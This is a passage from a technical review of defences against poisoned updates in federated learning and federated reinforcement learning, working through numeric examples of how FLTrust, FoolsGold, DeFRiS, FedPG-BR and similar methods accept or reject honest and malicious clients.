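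The score removes updates that point away from the trusted gradient, and the rescaling prevents a client from gaining influence by sending a longer vector. Since no client's score depends on the other clients, the method doesn't in principle need an honest majority, but the server's data must resemble the clients' data. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) cites FLTrust alongside FLTG, which belongs to the same family. According to its full title, FLTG is an angle-based defence whose weights account for heterogeneity.

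Suppose the server's gradient is (5, 0), and clients A, B and C send (10, 0), (4, 3) and (0, 5). Their cosines with the server's gradient are 1, 0.8 and 0. FLTrust shortens A's update to (5, 0), ignores C's, and averages A's and B's using their cosines as weights, which gives about (4.6, 1.3).

### Clients that are too alike

FoolsGold, from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), treats high similarity as a warning. It targets Sybil attacks, in which one attacker joins under many accounts. The accounts share a goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than those of honest clients with different data. The server computes weights in five steps:

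1. It adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far and computes the cosine $cs_{ij}$ between the totals of every pair of clients.
2. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other, $v_i = \max_j cs_{ij}$.
3. It "pardons" clients that are less suspicious than the one they resemble. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $cs_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$.
4. It sets $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j cs_{ij}$ and divides every $\alpha_i$ by the largest.
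5. It replaces $\alpha_i$ with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$ and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The constant $\kappa$ is 1 in the experiments.

With $\kappa = 1$, the last step gives a client no weight if its $\alpha_i$ is below 0.38 and full weight if its $\alpha_i$ is above 0.62, which is close to a yes-or-no decision.

FoolsGold gives the opposite result from FLTrust for the same three clients. In the first round, each client's total is its current update. The cosine is 0.8 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and 0 between A and C. C's highest similarity is lower than B's, so pardoning reduces C's similarity to B from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.45. The values of $\alpha$ for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.55, and dividing them by the largest gives 0.36, 0.36 and 1.

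| Client | Update | FLTrust score | FoolsGold weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | (0, 5) | 0 | 1 |

FLTrust excludes C, while FoolsGold uses only C's gradient. If A and B are honest clients with similar data and C is an attacker, the attacker controls the whole step under FoolsGold. If A and B are two accounts of one attacker, FoolsGold correctly excludes them, although accounts whose gradients agree with a trusted gradient can do little harm unless the server's data are unrepresentative.

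FoolsGold also misses an attacker with only one account, and its paper recommends combining it with a method such as Multi-Krum. The paper's standard set-up gave all the examples of each class to a single honest client, so honest clients differed as much as possible, though the paper also considers more evenly divided data. A fleet of identical robots would be the opposite case. Suppose nine honest robots share an environment and their gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with one another, while a tenth robot works in a different environment and has a similarity of 0.3 with each of them. The nine each get an $\alpha$ of 0.1, and the tenth gets 0.9 after pardoning. FoolsGold then gives the nine no weight, so only the tenth robot's gradient updates the policy.

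*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) uses similarity as evidence both for and against a client. Each client's score rises if its update is fairly close to the others and falls if its nearest neighbours are nearly identical. The server ignores the *f* clients with the lowest scores, so it rejects *f* honest clients even when nobody attacks. If it allows for three bad clients out of ten, that is a false positive rate of 30 per cent.

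In tests on CIFAR-10 with strong heterogeneity, no attack and one local step per round, PRODIGY reached 58.4 per cent accuracy, slightly below the 59.3 per cent for plain averaging. When three of the ten clients colluded by sending the same slightly shifted update, PRODIGY kept 55.9 per cent, while five other defences fell to between 10 and 12. Attacks that simply reversed an update were harder to defend against. When clients took ten local steps and smoothed their updates over rounds, PRODIGY reached only 46.7 per cent under this attack, against 64.0 for plain averaging. Ergisi and colleagues measured the distances between updates and found that a reversed update could be closer to an honest one than another honest update was.

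### Summary statistics

Comparing whole updates in pairs is slow when there are many clients and millions of parameters. Several detectors therefore reduce each update to a few numbers. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced SignGuard, which counts the positive, negative and zero entries in a random tenth of each update's coordinates. The server clusters the clients by these counts and keeps the largest cluster. It also drops any update whose norm is less than a tenth of the median or more than three times the median.

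SignGuard was tested on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and similar data on every client. Against four elaborate attacks, it kept at least 95 per cent of honest gradients and no malicious ones. Against simple reversal of the gradient, it kept only 69 per cent of honest gradients and let through 39 per cent of malicious ones. Reversal swaps the numbers of positive and negative elements, which were already roughly equal in that network, so the counts barely changed. Adding cosine similarity to the counts reduced the proportion of malicious gradients accepted to 10 per cent, but this version rejected 21 to 24 per cent of honest gradients whatever the attack.

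*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer fingerprint. It contains three measures of the update's length, each layer's share of that length, the mean, variance and skewness of the entries, the fraction of entries close to zero, and how much of the total the largest entries account for. The server measures each fingerprint's distance from the median fingerprint and rejects clients whose distance exceeds the median distance by more than a chosen number of median absolute deviations. The computation grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas Krum's grows with the square of that number.

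None of these statistics records which parameter changes in which direction. Suppose a layer's honest gradient is (−2, −1, 1, 2) and an attacker sends (2, 1, −1, −2). The entries are the same numbers in a different order, so the two fingerprints are identical, but the updates point in opposite directions. This example shows that Mahdavi and colleagues were wrong to conclude that an attacker can't be both stealthy and effective. They based that conclusion on an optimiser that reached a cosine of only 0.07 with its target when it closely matched an honest fingerprint, but their search missed updates like the one above.

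The reported accuracy figures also don't show how well TinyGuard detects attackers. When 10 of 50 clients reversed their updates, a model trained with TinyGuard to recognise handwritten digits reached 95.3 per cent accuracy. In a similar test by Xu and colleagues, with the digits spread evenly across clients, plain averaging reached 98.4 per cent with no detector. This is because ten reversed updates among 50 only shorten the average update to about 60 per cent of its length.

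Mahdavi and colleagues also report a "detection precision" of about 0.80. Precision normally means the share of rejected clients that are bad, so one in five rejected clients would be honest. But they don't define the term, and the figure stays between 0.798 and 0.811 when they change the threshold, the number of clients or the heterogeneity. If it were the share of clients classified correctly, a detector that rejected nobody would also score 0.80, because 80 per cent of the clients were honest. In the same set of tests, accuracy under reversal is 67.8 per cent, although what seems to be the same set-up reached 95.3 per cent elsewhere in the paper.

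*OptiGradTrust* (Karami, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2025) gives each client six scores. The first two are the cosine similarity between the client's update and a trusted gradient, which the server computes on 1,000 clean examples, and the share of the update's signs that match that gradient. The third is the update's average cosine similarity with the other clients' updates, and the fourth is its length. The fifth is the error when a neural network trained on past honest gradients reconstructs the update. The sixth is an estimated Shapley value, the average improvement in loss on the clean examples when the server adds the client to a random group of others. A learned model turns each client's six scores into a weight.

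Karami and colleagues report precision for a simpler version that accepts or rejects each client outright. Three of the ten clients were malicious, so rejecting clients at random would give a precision of 30 per cent on average.

| Data | Lowest precision (%) | Highest precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 27.6 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.5 | 100 |
| Synthetic brain scans | 42.9 | 75.0 |

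The lowest figure, for label flipping on digits, is slightly worse than chance. A server would get 42.9 per cent if it rejected all three malicious clients and four of the seven honest ones. Karami and colleagues use these results to argue for weighting clients rather than rejecting them outright, which seems reasonable. OptiGradTrust, which uses weights, averaged 98.1 per cent accuracy on moderately heterogeneous digits under five attacks, against 95.9 for FLTrust. The weights may still penalise honest clients, and the study doesn't report how much weight they lost. Its comparison with FLAME is doubtful, because the study cites a different system of that name, designed for people with several devices.

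### When the data are episodes

FLTrust and OptiGradTrust need a clean dataset that stays valid throughout training. In supervised learning, the same hundred labelled photographs can provide a trusted gradient in every round. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, so the server would need its own environment or simulator to collect fresh episodes in each round. It would also need enough episodes to estimate the gradient accurately. In the earlier example, a gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the true one took 810 episodes, while each client collected ten.

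If the server collects only ten, FLTrust will make many mistakes. Honest clients' cosines with the server's gradient then average 0.1. If these cosines are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 0.1, FLTrust gives no weight to one honest client in six and some weight to one reversed client in six. The server's choice of environment matters too. If the server of Tun and colleagues' robots had used an empty arena, its gradient late in training would have been short and mostly noise, and FLTrust would have shortened the grid robots' more useful updates to match.

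GShield assumes that agreement in the early rounds predicts agreement later, which is often untrue for policy gradients. If the expected cosine fell from 0.5 to 0.09, as in the earlier example, and the standard deviation in the safe rounds was 0.1, a typical honest client would be about four standard deviations from the mean, and GShield would reject nearly everyone. Sameera and colleagues leave continual updating of the baseline to future work. The problem is milder for OptiGradTrust's reconstruction network because the server retrains it every 20 rounds.

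Noise affects FoolsGold differently, because FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over many rounds, which averages out the noise. Two honest robots in identical environments might have a cosine of only 0.1 in one round of ten episodes each. If the true gradient kept its direction, the cosine between their totals would reach 0.9 after 81 rounds. As training continues, two honest robots with the same task therefore become harder to distinguish from one attacker with two accounts.

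OptiGradTrust's Shapley values and FedStrategist's choice of rule also depend on checking the model against held-out examples. The same 1,000 images always give the same loss for the same model, so the server can detect even a tiny improvement. A policy is judged by its average return instead, which the server can only estimate by running the policy. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 100 and one client's update raises the average by 5. To measure that difference with a standard error of 2.5, the server needs 3,200 episodes with the update and 3,200 without it. OptiGradTrust estimates Shapley values from 100 random orderings of the clients, so with ten clients it evaluates up to 1,000 combinations per round. Running 3,200 episodes for each would take up to about three million episodes per round. A fast simulator might make this possible, but a server that could collect that much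 experience itself would have little need for the clients.

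## Gradient fingerprints exchanged between peers

Unlike the server, a client has its own environment and a steady supply of fresh episodes. If clients exchange updates directly, each can compare the others' updates with what it has learned itself, and there is no central server that could fail or be taken over by an attacker. *DeFRiS* (Wang, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) tried this with twenty computing sites, which represent separate organisations. Each site learns to assign tasks, such as detecting falls in video or cleaning up medical images, to its own machines. It shares what it learns with at most five other sites, its neighbours.

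Each site compares gradient fingerprints to decide which neighbours to learn from. A gradient fingerprint is a short list of numbers that summarises how a site's policy rates machines. In *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2025), "fingerprinting" instead means that a client plants a marker in its own update to check whether a dishonest server is manipulating the aggregation.

### What the fingerprint measures

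The sites own different machines. Five rely mainly on cloud servers, five on edge servers close to the devices, and five on small devices such as Raspberry Pis, while the last five have an even mix. An ordinary policy network has one output for each action, so sites with different numbers of machines could not average their parameters. DeFRiS uses a network that scores one machine at a time instead. In state *s* it gives machine *n* the score $u_\theta(s,n)$, and the site picks that machine with probability

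$$\pi_\theta(n \mid s) = \frac{\exp u_\theta(s,n)}{\sum_{n'} \exp u_\theta(s,n')},$$

where the sum covers the machines able to run the task. The network's inputs include a vector $x_n$ of the machine's features, such as its capacity, current load, queue length and network connection. The fingerprint of site *i* is the average slope of the score with respect to those features over its last *K* samples:

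$$F_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \frac{\partial u_\theta(s_t, n_t)}{\partial x_{n_t}}.$$

In the experiments, *K* is 100. Each entry measures how much a small increase in one feature would raise or lower the score of the machine the site chose.

Suppose the only features are speed and load. A site with the fingerprint (0.8, −0.6) favours fast machines with little to do. A second site with (0.6, −0.8) gives load more weight, but the cosine between the two is still 0.96. A site that has learned to pick slow, busy machines might have the fingerprint (−0.8, 0.6), and its cosine with the first site is −1.

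This fingerprint is the gradient of a score with respect to the network's inputs, not its parameters, so despite its name it does not summarize policy gradients. Rewards do not enter the formula. A lucky or unlucky episode therefore affects the fingerprint only through the resulting policy, and the fingerprint need not shrink towards zero as training succeeds. The noise that lowers the cosine similarity between honest sites' policy gradients should be a much smaller problem here. But Wang and colleagues report no similarity scores, so we don't know how closely the fingerprints of honest sites agreed.

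### Choosing which neighbours to learn from

A site measures the network delay to ten randomly chosen sites and keeps up to five of the fastest as neighbours. After some rounds of local training, it exchanges fingerprints and policy parameters with them. It then computes the cosine between its own fingerprint and each neighbour's, $\text{sim}_{ij} = F_i \cdot F_j / (\|F_i\|\,\|F_j\|)$, and excludes every neighbour whose similarity is below

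$$\tau_i = \text{median}_j(\text{sim}_{ij}) - 3\,\text{MAD}_j(\text{sim}_{ij}).$$

The remaining neighbours, the set $A_i$, receive weights that rise steeply with similarity:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}_{ij}/\nu)}{\sum_{k \in A_i}\exp(\text{sim}_{ik}/\nu)}, \qquad \nu = 0.1.$$

The site finally mixes its own policy parameters with the weighted average of its neighbours' parameters:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow 0.7\,\theta_i + 0.3\sum_{j \in A_i} w_{ij}\,\theta_j.$$

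Suppose a site has six neighbours, one more than the maximum in the DeFRiS tests. Neighbour E is honest but has an unusual workload, and neighbour F is an attacker.

| Neighbour | Similarity | Distance from median | Weight after exclusion | Weight without exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.045 | 32% | 31% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.025 | 26% | 26% |
| C | 0.58 | 0.005 | 22% | 21% |
| D | 0.57 | 0.005 | 20% | 19% |
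| E (unusual) | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0 | 3.5% |
| F (attacker) | −0.40 | 0.975 | 0 | 0.001% |

The median similarity is 0.575 and the MAD is 0.035, so the limit is 0.575 − 3 × 0.035 = 0.47. The site rejects both E and F. Statisticians often multiply the MAD by about 1.48 to match the standard deviation of bell-shaped data. That would lower the limit to 0.42, and E would still fall below it.

The last column shows that the weights alone would have left the attacker with almost no influence. Excluding F matters only if its parameters are enormous, since a long enough vector can have an effect even at a weight of 0.001 per cent. Excluding E removes the small influence that the weights would have left it.

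The limit depends on how much the neighbours differ. If five neighbours have similarities of 0.97, 0.96, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.90, the median is 0.96, the MAD is 0.01 and the limit is 0.93. The site rejects the fifth neighbour, although that neighbour's fingerprint is only 26 degrees from the site's own.

Five numbers are also too few for a reliable MAD. Suppose all five neighbours are honest and their similarities are drawn uniformly at random from some range. In a very large group, the rule would reject nobody, because three MADs below the median lies outside the range. With five neighbours, it rejects at least one 25 per cent of the time, because three of the five values often lie close together and make the MAD small. The average false positive rate is about 6 per cent.

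Mistakes of this kind do less harm here than in a federation with one shared policy. An honest site that its neighbours reject keeps its own policy and can still learn from them, because it sets its own limit from the similarities it sees. A site only has to decide whether a neighbour's policy is likely to help with its own tasks, not whether the neighbour is an attacker or an unusual honest site. Sites that reject an unusual honest neighbour lose what they could have learned from it, for example about a rare kind of task that they will meet later.

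### The critic

Each site also trains a second network, called the critic, which predicts the return from each state and provides the baseline for the policy update. These predictions depend on a site's own machines and tasks, so the sites do not average their critics. They share the critics' gradients through a method called gradient tracking. Site *i* first averages its critic gradient $d_i$ with those of the neighbours it has accepted:

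$$\tilde d_i = \frac{1}{|A_i|+1}\sum_{j \in A_i \cup \{i\}} d_j.$$

It then updates a running direction $y_i$ and moves the critic's parameters $\omega_i$ along it:

$$y_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{|H_i|+1}\sum_{j \in H_i \cup \{i\}}\left(y_j + \tilde d_j^{\,\text{new}} - \tilde d_j\right), \qquad \omega_i \leftarrow \omega_i - 0.1\,y_i^{\text{new}}.$$

The difference $\tilde d_j^{\,\text{new}} - \tilde d_j$ is the latest change in site *j*'s averaged gradient, so a site learns when its neighbours have found a better direction.

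This formula is flawed because $H_i$ contains all of the site's neighbours, including those it has just rejected. Suppose a site has four honest neighbours and one attacker, which it has rejected. For some parameter, the site and its honest neighbours all have a running direction of 1, while the attacker sends −100. If the gradients have not changed, the site's new direction is (5 − 100)/6, or about −16, and the critic takes a large step the wrong way. In the next exchange, the site sends this value to its neighbours, some of which may have no direct link to the attacker.

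The policy has some protection against a bad critic because DeFRiS credits actions by generalised advantage estimation, which relies mostly on observed rewards at the settings DeFRiS uses. An error of 10 in the critic's prediction for one state biases the credit for the preceding action by only about 0.5, although it also adds noise. A larger error does proportionally more harm, and the formula does not limit what a neighbour can send.

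### Tests with malicious sites

Wang and colleagues made 30 per cent of the twenty sites malicious. They simulated hardware faults with random noise, deliberate attacks with reversed gradients, and intermittent network failures. They compared DeFRiS with a version that had no anomaly detection and with three earlier systems. MCM-FDRL averages the sites' parameters, TF-DDRL sends experience from all sites to a central learner, and VCPN trains several agents from shared experience. The table shows the final cost, averaged over ten runs, which weights response time and energy use equally. Lower is better.

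| System | No attack | 30% malicious | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFRiS | 0.185 | 0.218 | 17.8% |
| DeFRiS without anomaly detection | 0.185 | 0.435 | 135.1% |
| MCM-FDRL | 0.191 | 0.501 | 162.3% |
| TF-DDRL | 0.209 | 0.527 | 152.2% |
| VCPN | 0.433 | 0.757 | 74.8% |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as "over 8 times" better stability than the best-performing baseline. The figure is a ratio of percentage increases in cost, so it does not mean that DeFRiS withstands eight times as many attackers or performs eight times as well. The percentage increase for MCM-FDRL, the lowest-cost baseline with or without an attack, is 9.1 times that of DeFRiS, and for TF-DDRL it is 8.6 times. The ratio for VCPN is only 4.2, mainly because VCPN already performed badly without an attack.

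None of the three earlier systems had any defence against bad updates, so the comparison shows only that a defence is better than none. It does not test whether fingerprints work better than Krum, a coordinate-wise median or Fan and colleagues' filter for policy gradients. The fairest comparison in the table is with the version of DeFRiS without anomaly detection, whose cost rose 7.6 times as much as the full version's.

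Even that comparison is hard to interpret. If the version without detection kept its similarity weights, a neighbour with a clearly different fingerprint should have had almost no influence on the policy, as in the example with six neighbours, yet the cost more than doubled. The attackers may have sent very large parameters or fingerprints that resembled honest ones, or the damage may have come through the critic, where every neighbour has equal weight. That version may also have dropped the similarity weights. Wang and colleagues do not say which messages the attackers corrupted or how strong the noise was. The work they cite for gradient reversal is about gradient inversion, which reconstructs private data from gradients. They also give a single result for all three problems, so DeFRiS might handle network failures well and reversed gradients badly, or the other way round.

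A site that accepted nothing from its neighbours would be safe from all of these attacks, so Wang and colleagues left their fourth baseline, in which sites learn alone, out of the attack test. Its cost without an attack was 0.482, lower than the costs of MCM-FDRL, TF-DDRL and VCPN under attack. But this baseline uses a different learning algorithm from DeFRiS, and Wang and colleagues did not test a DeFRiS site training alone. If such a site reached a cost of about 0.218, the detector would have achieved no more than ending the cooperation would.

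Other results suggest that cooperation helped. With no attack, replacing the fingerprints with a plain average of policy parameters raised the cost from 0.185 to 0.242. Even under attack, DeFRiS had a lower cost than plain averaging among honest sites. These comparisons are the best evidence that the fingerprint captures a useful kind of similarity, though they don't separate the effect of the weights from that of exclusion.

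The study does not report how many malicious and how many honest neighbours the sites rejected. It also did not test an attacker that adapts to the detector, such as one using the Normalized attack of Fang and colleagues, which targets the angle between updates.

### Different policies with the same fingerprint

A fingerprint has one number per machine feature. The smallest policy network in the DeFRiS tests has two hidden layers of 128 units, with more than 16,000 parameters between them. Many different policies, including harmful ones, must therefore share the same fingerprint.

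One reason two different policies can have the same fingerprint is that fingerprints average over samples. Suppose half of a site's tasks process video, which needs fast machines, and half read sensors and cost less to run on slow machines. For a policy that matches tasks to machines correctly, the slope of the score for speed is +1 on video tasks and −1 on sensor tasks, and the slope for load is −0.5 on both. The average, which is the fingerprint, is (0, −0.5). A policy that sends video to slow machines and sensor readings to fast ones has the two speed slopes swapped, so its fingerprint is also (0, −0.5). The similarity is 1, although the second policy chooses the wrong speed for every task.

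The same averaging can make identical policies look different. Suppose two sites both use the good policy, but video makes up 80 per cent of tasks at the first site and 20 per cent at the second. Their fingerprints are (0.6, −0.5) and (−0.6, −0.5), which have a cosine of −0.18, so each site might reject the other even though their parameters are the same. In the DeFRiS tests, each type of site had a different mix of applications, so this error could have occurred there.

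A fingerprint also records the slopes of a policy's scores but not the scores themselves. Suppose a good policy scores each machine by the negative of its load, so that the slope is always −1. A harmful policy uses the same scores but adds 10 points to any machine that is more than half busy. Its slope is −1 everywhere except at the jump, so few samples would reveal the difference. But the harmful policy sends every task to a machine that is more than half busy, if there is one.

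Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a fingerprint, and DeFRiS has no separate check on it. If an attacker multiplies the last layer of its network by 10, all of its scores and slopes grow tenfold, but its fingerprint keeps the same direction. A policy that chose between two machines with probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent would then pick the first 99.995 per cent of the time and practically stop exploring.

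Having few features also makes chance agreement more likely. Two random vectors with 10,000 entries are almost always nearly perpendicular. With eight entries, about one random vector in ten has a cosine with a given fingerprint above the earlier example's limit of 0.47, so a site whose fault turns its fingerprint into random numbers would sometimes pass.

### Fingerprints that do not match the parameters

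Each site in DeFRiS computes and reports its own fingerprint, and the receiving site accepts it without checking that it matches the parameters to be averaged. An attacker can therefore copy the fingerprint that its victim sent in the last exchange and attach it to any parameters. It can also send a different copied fingerprint to each neighbour, whereas in a federation with a server it would have to send one message that passed a single test.

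Suppose the attacker in the example with six neighbours reports a copy of the site's own fingerprint, so that its similarity is 1 instead of −0.40. The median rises to 0.59 and the MAD falls to 0.025, so the limit becomes 0.515. The site still rejects the unusual honest neighbour. Because the weights rise steeply with similarity, the attacker, which had almost no weight before, now has 94 per cent. The neighbours' average makes up 30 per cent of the new policy, so the attacker contributes 28 per cent of it. If some parameter is 1 at every honest site and the attacker sends −5, one exchange changes the site's value from 1 to about −0.68.

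The receiving site could close this gap by computing the fingerprint itself. It already has the neighbour's parameters, so it could run the neighbour's network on its own last 100 decisions and average the slopes. This would take extra computation, but a false report would no longer help an attacker. Two sites with the same policy would also have a similarity of 1, whatever their workloads. The attacker would then need a harmful policy whose average slopes pass the comparison, like the one that swaps the machines for video and sensor tasks.

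Another solution is to compare the parameters directly. *Towards Attack-Tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* does this for supervised learning with a method called FedCPA. It relies on the observation that honest clients' models agree on which parameters matter most and which matter least, while poisoned models do not. Suppose the three most important parameters are numbers 2, 5 and 9 in one honest model and 2, 5 and 7 in another. A poisoned model whose top three are 1, 4 and 8 would stand out. Because the test uses the submitted models themselves, a client can't pass it by sending a separate, false summary.

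Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) brought critical parameter analysis to federated reinforcement learning. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) lists their paper among the defences against malicious messages or updates. The reliability of a test that compares clients' most important parameters depends on how it measures importance. If the important parameters are those that changed most in the last round, a reversed update has the same ones as the honest update, and the test misses it. Noisy policy gradients would also make the test flag honest clients. When noise decides which parameters change most, two honest clients' lists of the top 100 out of 10,000 parameters share only one entry on average. Measuring importance over many rounds would reduce the noise, but it would take longer to reveal a client that turns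 malicious.

### When most neighbours are bad

In the attack test, six of the twenty sites were malicious, so honest sites had a clear majority overall. But a site with five neighbours is connected to only a small part of the network. If an honest site's neighbours were a random five of the other nineteen, at least three of them would be malicious 15 per cent of the time. On average, about two of the fourteen honest sites would have mostly malicious neighbours.

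The outcome depends on whether the attackers hide. Suppose they do not, and a site has two honest neighbours with similarities of 0.60 and 0.58 and three attackers with −0.40, −0.41 and −0.42. The median is −0.40 and the limit is −0.46, so the site accepts all five. The weights still protect its policy, because the three attackers together receive less than 0.01 per cent of the total weight. This protection comes from comparing neighbours with the site's own fingerprint. A server that compared these five clients only with each other would favour the attackers. The critic has no such protection, and three of the six gradients in its average come from attackers.

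If the three attackers imitate the site's fingerprint and reach similarities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, the limit rises to 0.86. The site then rejects both honest neighbours and takes the whole 30 per cent of its new policy from the attackers.

Attackers can also try to create such a majority. Sites choose their neighbours by network delay, and neighbours recommend other sites that might be faster, so a malicious neighbour can recommend its accomplices. The site measures the delay itself before it switches, but accomplices on well-connected machines nearby would pass that check. Sites ignore past similarity scores when they choose neighbours, so a neighbour that a site rejects in every round can keep its place as long as its connection is fast.

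Jordan and colleagues also removed the server, but they require all honest clients to agree on nearly the same policy. They proved how many episodes this takes when fewer than a quarter of all clients are bad, whatever the bad clients send. DeFRiS was tested above that limit, with 30 per cent bad clients, but it has no such proof, and the attackers in the test did not choose their messages to defeat the detector.

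## Filtering policy gradients by distance from a median

When all clients face the same environment, gradients from honest clients differ only by sampling noise, so a trusted server can treat any gradient too far from the majority as suspect. This test is simpler than fingerprints. Fan and colleagues built it into FedPG-BR (Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Resilience), the first method for federated reinforcement learning to combine such a filter with a proof of convergence. Attacks designed to get past such filters have since defeated FedPG-BR, but researchers still use it as the standard comparison, as Zheng and Chen did in 2026.

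### The two filtering rules

For their method, Fan and colleagues assume that the gradient from any single episode lies within a noise bound $\sigma$ of the true gradient, whatever the policy. An average of such gradients does too, so the averaged gradients of two honest clients differ by at most $2\sigma$. They also assume that more than half of the clients are honest.

In each round the server receives *K* gradients and applies a threshold in three steps:

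1. It finds every gradient that lies within the threshold of more than half of the *K* gradients, counting itself. These are the "vector medians".
2. It averages the vector medians and takes the one nearest to that average as the centre.
3. It accepts every gradient within the threshold of the centre and averages the accepted ones.

The server starts with a threshold that depends on how many episodes each client collected. If fewer than $(1-\alpha)K$ gradients pass, it repeats the steps with a threshold of $2\sigma$. Here $\alpha$ is the share of bad clients the server allows for. With $K = 10$ clients and $\alpha = 0.3$, the server uses this fallback when fewer than seven gradients pass.

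In the first example, four of the seven clients were honest, with gradients (3, 4), (3, 5), (2, 4) and (4, 4). If $\sigma$ is 1 and the first threshold is 1.34, only (3, 4) lies within the threshold of at least four gradients, including itself, so it becomes the centre. The other three honest gradients are 1 away from it, so the server accepts them. The reversed and enlarged gradients are 10 away and the rotated one, (4, 3), is 1.41 away, so the server rejects all three. Four accepted gradients are enough if the server allows for three bad clients. With a threshold of 2, the centre would be the same, but the server would also accept the rotated gradient.

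### Setting the first threshold

An average over *B* episodes is usually much closer to the true gradient than $\sigma$, because independent errors partly cancel. Pinelis's inequality, a standard result about sums of random vectors, gives a figure for this. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all honest gradients lie within $\sigma\sqrt{V/B}$ of the true one, where $V = 2\ln(2K/\delta)$. Two honest gradients can be twice as far apart as that, so the first threshold is

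$$\mathfrak{T} = 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{V}{B}}.$$

The number $\delta$ is the accepted risk that some honest client falls outside the range. The convergence proof requires it to be at most 1/(5*KB*). For ten clients with 48 episodes each, the largest allowed $\delta$ is 1/2,400, which makes *V* equal to 2 ln 48,000, or about 21.6, and the threshold about $1.34\sigma$.

With 16 episodes per client, *V* is about 19.4 and the threshold is $2.2\sigma$, so the first rule is looser than the fallback. The proof excludes this case because it requires $2K/\delta \le e^{B/2}$. This condition is equivalent to $V \le B$, so it holds only when the first threshold is at most $2\sigma$. With ten clients, each needs at least 20 episodes to meet it.

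In their experiments, Fan and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.6 instead, which gives much tighter thresholds for ten clients:

| Episodes per client | Threshold with $\delta$ = 1/(5*KB*) | Threshold with $\delta$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.20σ | 1.32σ |
| 32 | 1.61σ | 0.94σ |
| 48 | 1.34σ | 0.76σ |
| 500 | 0.46σ | 0.24σ |

With $\delta$ at 0.6, the inequality guarantees only a 40 per cent chance that every honest gradient is in range in a given round. The bound is conservative, so the real chance is probably much higher, but the theorem doesn't cover these settings.

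The value of $\sigma$ is also uncertain. The server estimates it, and the experiments used 0.06 for balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), 0.07 for landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and 0.9 for the running robot HalfCheetah. The assumption requires a bound that no episode exceeds under any policy. Fan and colleagues give a general limit on the length of a single-episode gradient, but with their CartPole settings and no baseline it is 500,000 times *G*, the limit on how fast the log-probability of an action can change. That limit is surely far higher than necessary, but nothing shows that 0.06 is high enough. Jordan and colleagues, who include Fan, later replaced the assumption with a limit on the variance, which allows rare extreme episodes.

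### How far off an accepted gradient can be

Fan and colleagues argue that every gradient accepted under the fallback lies within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient, whatever the attacker sends. A vector median is within $2\sigma$ of more than half of the gradients. More than half are also honest, so at least one honest gradient is within $2\sigma$ of the vector median, which puts the median within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient.

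The average of the vector medians is closer to the true gradient. If every bad client is $3\sigma$ away and every honest one is $\sigma$ away, the average is at most $(1+2\alpha)\sigma$ away, which is less than $2\sigma$. The server picks the vector median nearest to this average as the centre, and Fan and colleagues conclude that this centre must be within $\sigma$ of the true gradient. All honest gradients are then within $2\sigma$ of the centre and pass, and nothing more than $3\sigma$ from the true gradient can pass. The same argument for the first rule gives a limit of $3\sigma\sqrt{V/B}$, or about $2\sigma$ for ten clients with 48 episodes each.

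The conclusion about the centre isn't always true, because the vector median nearest to the average may belong to a bad client. Suppose gradients are single numbers, measured from the true gradient in units of $\sigma$. Seven honest clients all send 1, and three bad clients send 1.25, 3 and 3.25. Under the fallback, every gradient except 3.25 is a vector median, and the average of those nine is 1.25. The server therefore centres on the bad client's 1.25 and accepts all ten gradients, including 3.25.

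A similar arrangement makes the fallback reject an honest client. If six honest clients send 1, the seventh sends −1, and the bad clients send 1.22, 3 and 3, the centre is 1.22 and the seventh client is 2.22 away. Both cases should be rare, because they need honest errors that lean the same way and attackers who know those errors. Accepted gradients are always within $5\sigma$ of the true gradient, because they are within $2\sigma$ of the centre and the centre is within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient.

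A more practical weakness is the condition that triggers the fallback. Fan and colleagues say the fallback ensures that the server always includes every honest client, but the server counts how many gradients pass without knowing which come from honest clients. If four honest and three bad gradients pass the first rule, the count is seven, so the fallback doesn't run and the server excludes three honest clients. Even with no bad clients, the first rule can reject up to three honest ones in every round without triggering the fallback. Fan and colleagues don't report a false positive rate, so we don't know how often the server excluded honest clients.

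### Distance and direction

The algorithm has only one test, a gradient's Euclidean distance from the centre. Later papers by Fang and colleagues and by Zheng and Chen say, in similar terms, that the server accepts a gradient if it matches the median in direction and magnitude, although Fang and colleagues describe the distance test in their appendix.

The difference matters because a distance limit restricts direction only when the centre's length is large compared with the threshold. If the centre has length 5 and the threshold is 1.34, an accepted gradient can point at most 16 degrees away from the centre. If the centre has length 0.5, the same threshold accepts a gradient of length 0.8 pointing in the opposite direction.

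This becomes more likely as training succeeds, because the true gradient shrinks while $\sigma$ stays fixed. In the HalfCheetah experiments, the first threshold was about 0.69. Multiplying a gradient by −2.5 moves it by 3.5 times its length, so without noise this attack would pass the filter once the true gradient was shorter than about 0.2. If three of ten clients did this, training would then stall.

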